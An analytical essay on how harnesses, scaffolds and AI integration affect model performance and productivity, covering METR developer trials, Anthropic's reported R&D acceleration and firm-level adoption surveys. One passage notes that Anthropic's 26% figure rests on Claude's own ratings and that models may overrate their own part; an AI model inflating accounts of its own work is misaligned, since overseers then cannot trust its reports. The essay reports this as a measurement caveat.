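Very small models depend heavily on the harness. Wang and Huang (2026) built *Mingbird*, a harness for models that run on an ordinary computer. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.27 in the best of three rival harnesses, where it often stopped within two minutes without producing anything. Their explanation is that a large model already checks its work when needed and continues until the job is finished, while a small one needs software to make it do so.

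Larger models can write the surrounding software, called a scaffold, for smaller ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini on questions about what other people believe, and raised its average score by 0.275. Scaffolds built for stronger models produced smaller gains.

It is still unclear how the benefit of a harness changes with size among small models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses. The Mingbird harness scored highest at every size, though its makers ran the test. Its advantage could appear to grow with model size if the comparison included a harness that none of the small models could use properly. It could also appear to shrink, because the best harnesses reached the maximum score on many tasks, or to peak in the middle, because of a model from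 a different family.

Mingbird's success with a 0.75-billion-parameter model also shows that a model too weak for OpenCode is not too weak for every harness.

### When a model can learn its harness's job

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a model can learn to do what its surrounding software does. They put a small model in a harness that searched for solutions, recorded the search, and trained a second model of the same size on the records. The second model then had to solve the problems without the harness. On puzzles with nested brackets and on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, it never did as well as the first model with the harness, whatever the amount or mixture of training data.

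A road map shows why. Suppose a model can only answer whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A harness can use it to find out whether any route leads from York to Bath:

1. It starts a list of reachable towns with York.
2. It asks the model which roads leave each town on the list.
3. It adds any new towns and repeats step 2.
4. It stops when Bath appears or when there are no new towns to add.

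Each question is trivial, but the number of rounds depends on the map. A model that has to answer in one pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Gai and colleagues proved that no such model of reasonable size can solve every map, assuming the widely believed conjecture that the complexity class TC⁰ does not contain all of the class NL. Route-finding on one-way roads is among the hardest problems in NL, and such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰.

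The proof still holds if the model is allowed to write a chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. For a million towns, the chain would be a small multiple of 20 steps long.

Three changes narrowed or closed the gap in the experiments: a larger model, a simpler harness, and a longer chain of reasoning, which was tested on arithmetic. The simpler harness only deleted a fixed number of tokens after a mistake and tried again, and a model of the same size learned to match it on familiar kinds of problems.

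So a model can learn to do in one pass what its harness does in many calls if the harness adds only a little simple computation. To replace a longer search, the model needs to be larger or to write out more of the steps. Reasoning models write very long chains of steps, so the proof doesn't rule out that they could absorb the harness's work. But that work then moves into the model's output, and the extra tokens still cost money.

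The experiments also trained models to imitate recorded searches. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for o1, does not rely on imitation and might teach models to do more of the search themselves.

The theory is also consistent with Rajasekaran's view. A larger model can do the work of an old harness itself, but its size is still fixed, and a harness that searches can let it do more than it could in one pass.

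### How much training is a harness worth?

In Gai and colleagues' test on competition mathematics, a model about 2.4 times as large could replace 84 extra calls. A model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 43.6% of the problems in a harness that made 85 calls and combined the answers. After training on records of those runs, the same model solved about 36% in one pass. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap in one pass.

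Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had proposed a general exchange rate of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, then

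compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, Toolformer, a model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests at least as much as 20 times the training computing would have. The table shows some of the estimates of such gains.

| Technique | Type of test | Equivalent training compute | Cost of running the model |
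|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics and dates | over 20× | 1× |
| Step-by-step prompting | Many benchmarks | over 9× | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26× | 200× |
| An agent that learns from its mistakes (LATS) | Short programs | over 10× | about 80× |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | over 3,900× | 1× |

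If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, a gain equivalent to 10 times the compute would equal about 20 months of growth. But each figure applies to particular tests, while more training usually improves a model at many other things. InstructGPT, for example, did not improve on many language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single figure.

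These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they describe are long out of date and developers have built several of the techniques into training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) later estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models had a gain equivalent to about 10 times the training compute. This figure measures the effect of a technique already built into training, so it does not show how much surrounding software adds to a current model. Davidson and colleagues did not know whether gains would shrink as models grew, and noted that some techniques, including step-by-step prompting, worked better with larger models.

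### What stays outside the model

Training compute cannot substitute for some parts of a harness, because those parts do no reasoning. In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) read the source code of three harnesses and traced how they had changed.

LangChain's deepagents began with almost everything included. Its developers have since removed its standard instructions and its explanations of how to use tools. They also removed planning from the default set-up, keeping it as an option for one model. Pi began as a minimal harness with four tools. Its main loop is still 796 lines long, but the project around it has grown to about 146,000 lines, including a detailed design for resuming work after a crash and a large catalogue of different models' quirks.

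The third harness, from DeepSeek, has ended up with a similar structure. All three have a small or borrowed loop, a replayable record of each session, and standard places to attach extensions. They store each model's quirks as data and load information only when the agent needs it. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers know one another's work and DeepSeek's harness reuses some of Pi's code. Dai also did not measure whether any of these changes improved results. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of another harness. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled the harness's token use.

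Still, the history of deepagents fits Brown's prediction and the history of Pi fits Rajasekaran's. Developers are removing advice to the model on how to think and adding software that stores work and connects to other systems. A better model may need less advice, but it cannot restore a session that nobody saved or give itself permission to open a file. None of the three harnesses yet keeps a record that an outsider could check for tampering, and a bank or a hospital might require such a record however good the model is.

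## How much faster do people and laboratories work with AI?

Better models and harnesses matter in practice only if they help people get more done. Benchmarks don't include people, so researchers have also run experiments in which people do their own jobs with and without AI. The best-known experiment found that AI made skilled programmers slower.

### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

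*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study of the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

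The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. It comes from 16 developers who used models several generations old on code they knew very well. Their misjudgement is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In this trial those estimates were wrong by nearly 40 percentage points, and the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

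### Why the experiment stopped working

In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table scales them to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Developers | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
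| Follow-up, returning developers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Follow-up, new developers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both of the later intervals include 100, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

A randomised trial needs people who will accept either condition, but by late 2025 a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without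 AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on three of them and saves 5% on each of the other seven. The average saving is 18.5%, but researchers would measure only 5% if the developer kept those first three tasks out of the study.

Agents also made it hard to record how long a task took. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they reported for a task were not comparable with those from the first trial. Others said that AI changed which tasks they attempted, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.

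*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from early 2026, tried to estimate the speedup hidden by the missing tasks. It found a speedup of about 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect raised the estimate to 20%, which is still modest compared with the speedups some developers claimed for themselves.

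METR is considering several new study designs, but the obvious ones have drawbacks. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks stops them from holding tasks back, but they are then no longer doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing also stops them from holding tasks back, but would drive away even more of the developers who are enthusiastic about AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept a few days without AI.

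### Customer support, office work, product design and hiring

In other occupations, field experiments have mostly found gains, although they tested assistants much weaker than today's agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The company rolled it out in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality.

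Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. The experiment covered one exercise, and a good proposal still has to pass the company's testing and budgeting before it becomes a product.

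*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied AI doing a whole step of the work, the job interview. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to do worse.

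The experiment most relevant to integration covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave randomly chosen workers an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. After three months, those who used the tool were spending two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work they did. The researchers left each firm's procedures as they were, so a firm that reorganised around the tool might have gained more.

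### What Anthropic reports about its own work

AI laboratories should have fewer of these problems than almost anyone. Their staff know the models well, can use them without the usual limits, and build many of their tools themselves. If poor integration is the main obstacle elsewhere, laboratories should show how much AI helps when most of that obstacle is gone.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

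Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development AI leads, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

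The figure that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development depends on Claude's own ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator then rated how far AI had automated it. Models tend to favour their own output, so they may also overrate their own part in a project.

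Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the numbers as a way for outsiders to follow this work, and promises to bring in independent evaluators to monitor these figures. Outsiders have few other sources. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies."

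### METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how much faster the company was working. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic, but did not ask to try its unreleased models.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team was not unanimous.

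The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it is.

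It is harder to tell how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though one Anthropic researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the 80% guess is right, AI on its own would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Across METR's plausible range, the multiple would be between about 1.2 and 2.6 (calculated here).

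Readers cannot check most of the case for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

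Anthropic's public report in August estimated the speedup at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The speedup was still larger than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

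### Why 45 times the code brings only twice the progress

Anthropic's numbers look inconsistent until one considers what each of them measures.

| What changed at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | over 45 times |
| Staff's estimates of how much faster the best internal model makes them | about 12 times |
| Pace at which its models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times |

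The first gap, between code and useful work, arises partly because code that takes little effort to write tends to be less valuable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this argument in 2025, when it guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. The same applies to experiments. A researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. People had not thought these extra experiments worth two days of work, so if AI cuts the time for such an experiment from 16 hours to one, the researcher does not become 16 times as useful.

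In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. It warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The 12 in the table is weaker still. It comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. More formal surveys have had problems too. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, similarly wanted to know exactly what the company had asked and how long people had spent answering.

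The second gap, between a person's speed and the organisation's, exists because someone still has to review the code, test it and decide what to do next. Suppose a team writes 50 changes a week and can review 60. If AI triples the number written to 150, the team can still release only 60, which is 20% more than before, and the other 90 wait for review.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company saw this as a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall speed. Agents can take over some of the reviewing, as they did when Sumner ported Bun. Testing then becomes the constraint. In AI research, testing often means waiting for a training run, and writing code faster does not shorten the run or provide more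 chips for it.

Decisions are the hardest part of research to speed up. Someone has to choose which of ten cheap experiments to follow up with an expensive one, and notice when a surprising result comes from a fault in the set-up. These tasks resemble the research tasks on which models did worst in Epoch's tests.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in three steps from the twofold figure to the speedup researchers would need. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

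1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Call the growth from these g_C and g_A. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, growth from algorithms must rise by a factor of 2 + g_C/g_A. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of the work done. A two- to threefold rise then takes four to nine times as much work.
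3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a further speedup just to keep the pace. Cotra's rough guess for the total is about ten times.

This logic explains how staff could be many times faster while the company moves only twice as fast. The figure of ten is much less certain, because it depends heavily on the second step. For a 2.5-fold rise in algorithmic progress, researchers would have to do about 6 times as much work if labour and computing power matter equally, 3.7 times as much if labour has a weight of 70%, and 21 times as much if it has a weight of 30% (calculated here). Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 from the staff polls. But the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down, so the polls add little support for the figure.

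### Is integration what separates laboratories from other firms?

Many ordinary companies report little return from AI, while Anthropic may have doubled the pace of its main work. The simplest explanation is that AI is better integrated into the work at Anthropic. Its agents can access the code and records they need, and its engineers can change a tool that gets in the way. The 7,137 office workers were given a new tool, but their jobs otherwise stayed the same.

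Laboratories also differ from other firms in the type of work they do. Much of Anthropic's work is programming, which has automatic tests and a written record of past decisions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

Laboratories also use models that nobody else has. Anthropic's staff use internal models before the public does, and some of those models are never released. They can also run agents on a scale that few customers could afford. Part of the difference that seems to come from better integration is therefore due to better models and larger budgets.

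METR's open-source developers help separate these explanations, because they also write code and have no security department blocking agents from their projects. In late 2025 their measured time savings were only 4% to 18%. The true figures were probably higher, and the tools were older than those Anthropic uses now. Even so, suitable work and unrestricted access were apparently not enough to make people several times faster with the models of that time.

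Anthropic's own history is better evidence because it covers the same company over time. In February 2026 its staff were already experts with in-house tools and wide access, yet Claude led under 1% of research and development. Six months later it led 26%. The company surely improved its tools and habits in that time, but its models also improved a great deal, and that is the more likely cause of such a large change. The jump may look more sudden than it was, because a task counts only once Claude's role changes from "collaborates" to "leads", and many tasks could have been close to that threshold in February. Even so, this suggests that the model was still the main limit on how much work AI could lead at the start of the year, at the company where integration was probably best.

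It is less clear what limits Anthropic now. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of its analysis. Anthropic's public statements about code review suggest that other firms will meet the same obstacle. A bank that gave agents full access to its systems would soon have more finished work than its staff could check, and probably fewer automatic tests to help them.

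## Why do many companies see little return from capable models?

Few ordinary companies use AI enough for checking its work to be their main problem. Surveys in 2026 found that many companies use AI, but mostly for a few tasks, and that most managers see no effect on productivity or jobs.

### How many companies use AI, and for what

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late September and early October 2026, 24.6% had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Averaging six rounds of the survey, Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

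Other counts are much higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) gives 55% for Finnish enterprises in spring 2026, and 83% for those with at least 100 employees. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may not be typical.

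Much of the spread between surveys comes from which firms they count and what they ask. The Census Bureau covers nearly all employers outside farming, so a café with three staff counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it began asking about any business function, the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which could shift the measured rate again.

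Comparing countries helps separate the effect of the models from other factors. The Finnish rate rose by 17 points in a year to 38% in 2025, when the European Union average was 20.0% according to data.europa.eu. Finnish companies could buy much the same models as companies elsewhere in the EU, so the gap probably reflects differences in industries, skills and management.

Most of this use is shallow. Among US firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. Workers used it mainly to write or edit text, look things up and analyse documents. Bonney and colleagues also report that 66% of firms used AI only to help people with their tasks, and that 71% of those that had replaced tasks with AI replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those asked, so the sample may not be fully representative.

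Europe looks similar. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, October 2026) reported on a European Commission survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI or software that helps manage staff. Most of those companies called their use limited and experimental.

### Small effects so far

Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's labour productivity over the past three years, and that more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

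The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled their output during that time, they would gain only 1.5 hours' worth of work, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use it more, but such light use could explain small effects however capable the models are.

The measure of productivity matters too. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. If AI saves each salesperson at the linen wholesaler four hours a week, sales per employee will not change unless the wholesaler sells more or employs fewer people. The staff may use the time to answer customers more carefully, which is a real benefit but does not show up in this measure.

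Effects on jobs are equally hard to find. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over six months, 2.0% said it had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier.

Danish records provide a better test than managers' impressions. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI with monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours for workers who took up chatbots with those for workers who did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out lasting differences between the two groups.

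Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers said that chatbots made them more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for either workers or workplaces, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same at workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. This weakens the claim about organisation, because if lack of investment were the main obstacle, those workplaces should have shown larger effects. But the study measured pay and hours, not output or profit, and its records end before agents came into wide use.

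Some studies find that companies using AI perform better. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that labour productivity was higher where more companies used AI, especially for recognising images and automating processes. Bonney and colleagues found that US firms using AI more broadly also performed better. Neither result shows that AI caused the better performance. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI. Good managers may also both run a firm well and adopt new tools early.

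### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

The best-known figure on this subject comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. It was published by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report drew on interviews and surveys at 52 organisations and a review of 300 publicly announced projects.

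The figure comes from a count of how far organisations got with custom or specialised AI tools. Of all the organisations, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had started a pilot and 5% had put one into production. So 80% never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that ran one reached production. For general chatbots, about 83% of pilots led to full use.

The definition of success is also loose. MIT NANDA counted a specialised tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A project with modest savings, or one whose results nobody had measured, would count as a failure. Estrada (2025), writing in Fortune, narrowed the definition by describing the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". This narrower definition would exclude some of the largest gains in the report, which came from cutting costs. Some companies,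 for example, saved $2–10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts.

Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with the 5%. MIT NANDA found that tools built with outside partners were deployed about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built internally. If those rates are right, the overall rate must be at least about 33%, which is well above 5% and even above one in four. The report does warn that organisations defined success differently and that its figures come from interviews, not company accounts.

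MIT NANDA attributed the failures to the companies' approach rather than the quality of the models. In its view, most tools did not learn from feedback or fit into how people worked. But nobody tested this by putting a better model into a failing project, or by giving the same tool to similar companies that differed only in how well they integrated it. Survey respondents also rated concerns about model quality as the second most common barrier, after reluctance to adopt new tools.

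MIT NANDA played down these concerns because many of the same people were happy with ChatGPT. One lawyer preferred drafting with ChatGPT to using her firm's $50,000 contract analysis tool, although the vendor claimed that both used the same underlying technology. If the vendor was right, the fault lay in the software around the model. But she did not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts either, because it repeated its mistakes and did not learn from her edits. Fixing that might take only better notes, or it might take a model that can learn on the job, so her complaint is equally consistent with the limit being the software or the model.

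The report's evidence on speed more directly supports the claim that organisation limits returns. The best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to get from a pilot to full use, while companies with over $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer. Both groups could buy the same models. The comparison is unfair to the large companies, though, because it sets their typical time against the smaller companies' best times. MIT NANDA also has an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommends NANDA's technology as part of the solution.

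### What surveys of barriers can show

Many surveys ask companies what stops them from using AI more. In the European Commission's survey, companies mentioned high costs and a shortage of skills. Such answers show which problems are most common, which can help a government decide whether to offer training or advice, but they do not show which problem is the bottleneck.

Suppose 100 companies have each had an AI project fail, and each project needed both usable data and a model with good enough judgement. Sixty companies lacked both, 20 lacked only the data and 20 lacked only the model. Where the data was unusable, the agent never got far enough for anyone to notice its poor judgement, so in a survey 80 companies would blame the data and 20 would blame the model. But fixing only the data would rescue 20 projects, improving only the model would rescue a different 20, and the remaining 60 would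 need both.

The labels are also ambiguous, since "unreliable output" may mean that the model reasoned badly or that it was given last year's price list. Companies also predict their use of AI better than its results. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that in late 2025 just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% then did. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

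### Four sets of models and 44 invoices

A company can learn more by changing only the model. Businesses rarely do this, but a master's project at MIT did it for supplier invoices. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, a World Economic Forum article, Teo describes how two students worked with a company that handles over $75 billion of invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors and either resolves them or passes them to a person, then ran it with four sets of models on the same 44 test invoices.

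| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model, premium document reader | 91% resolved |
| Budget models | 95% resolved |
| Mid-priced models | 100% resolved |
| Strongest reasoning model, cheaper document reader | About 68% more computation per invoice |

The most expensive set came last. All the failures happened when the agent had to weigh five competing rules to decide whether an invoice was a duplicate. Teo says the strongest model hedged on borderline cases that a simpler model just flagged. In the last set, the cheaper reader produced messier text that the agent had to spend computation cleaning before it could start, so the choice of one model changed how much work another had to do.

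The ranking could easily be due to chance. The premium set failed on four invoices that the mid-priced set resolved, and it resolved none that the mid-priced set failed on. If the two sets were equally good, all four differences would favor the same set one time in eight (calculated here). The four failures also came from the same task, so they may share a single cause that a clearer instruction would remove.

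The test shows that cheaper models were good enough for this job. But the students had chosen invoices with clearly defined errors, much as benchmark designers choose problems with definite answers. Teo accepts that results might differ on the ambiguous invoices that human teams find hardest. The hedging could also be a weakness of the model itself, since good judgement includes knowing when a match is close enough.

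Changing the orchestration did not change accuracy. The students compared a simple sequence of agents with a design in which a supervising agent checked each result and could send it back. The supervised design was slower and used more computation, but it resolved exactly the same invoices.

Two of the company's regional divisions already differed by 30 percentage points, more than three times the gap between the best and worst sets of models. One processed 97% of its invoices without human help and the other only 67%. The obstacles included suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment, and credit notes that existing systems could not handle. We can't conclude from this that the organisation matters more than the model, because the two divisions deal with different suppliers and Teo does not report testing the agents on the second division's harder invoices. A better model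 might handle many of them.

### When the commonest tasks are the ones AI does worst

A system can score well on average and still be poor at the work a particular company does most. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a company's losses from AI errors exceed what a benchmark suggests exactly when the company uses AI most for the tasks the system handles worst.

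Here is an example with invented numbers for the linen wholesaler. The benchmark gives three types of task equal weight, but most of the wholesaler's work concerns disputed deliveries.

| Task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of wholesaler's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quotes | 2% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Invoices | 5% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Disputed deliveries | 30% | 33.3% | 60% |
| Average error rate | | 12.3% | 19.4% |

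If e is the error rate on each type of task, w its share of the company's work and b its share of the benchmark, the gap between the two averages is

Σ (w − b)·e,

which here is about 7 percentage points. Suppose a new model makes no errors at all on quotes and invoices. The benchmark's error rate falls to 10%, but the wholesaler's falls only to 18%. Halving the errors on disputed deliveries would cut the wholesaler's rate to 10.4%.

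This explanation covers limits in both intelligence and integration. The agent may handle disputes badly because it misjudges which side is right, or because nobody scans the drivers' delivery notes, but the calculation is the same either way. The wholesaler could wait for a better model, scan the notes, or leave disputes to people and use the agent for quotes.

To choose well, a company has to know where the system is weak. In an earlier version, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans compares an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks it knows how to do, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span under their feet is

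0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A company that holds back from a system with good benchmark scores may be making a sensible choice, like someone who stays off a bridge because they cannot see its pylons. If the spans average 5 metres and any span over 6 metres is too risky, the average makes the bridge look safe. But when the pylons are placed at random, the span under a walker at any moment averages 10 metres.

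One way to make the bridge useful is to double the number of pylons, which shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average to 3.4, short enough to cross without looking. This is like improving the model. The other way is for the walker to learn where the pylons are and use only the short spans, as a company does when it finds out which tasks it can safely hand over. Gans shows that this knowledge is most valuable while the system is too unreliable to use blindly, and becomes less valuable once the system is good enough everywhere. Learning it can be slow, because success on one task may be weak evidence of success on the next. The theory describes one way low returns could arise, but it has not been fitted to data from companies, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

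### Electric motors and the cost of reorganising

Even a reliable system may bring little return until a company changes the way it works. The electric motor is the standard example. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) points out that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

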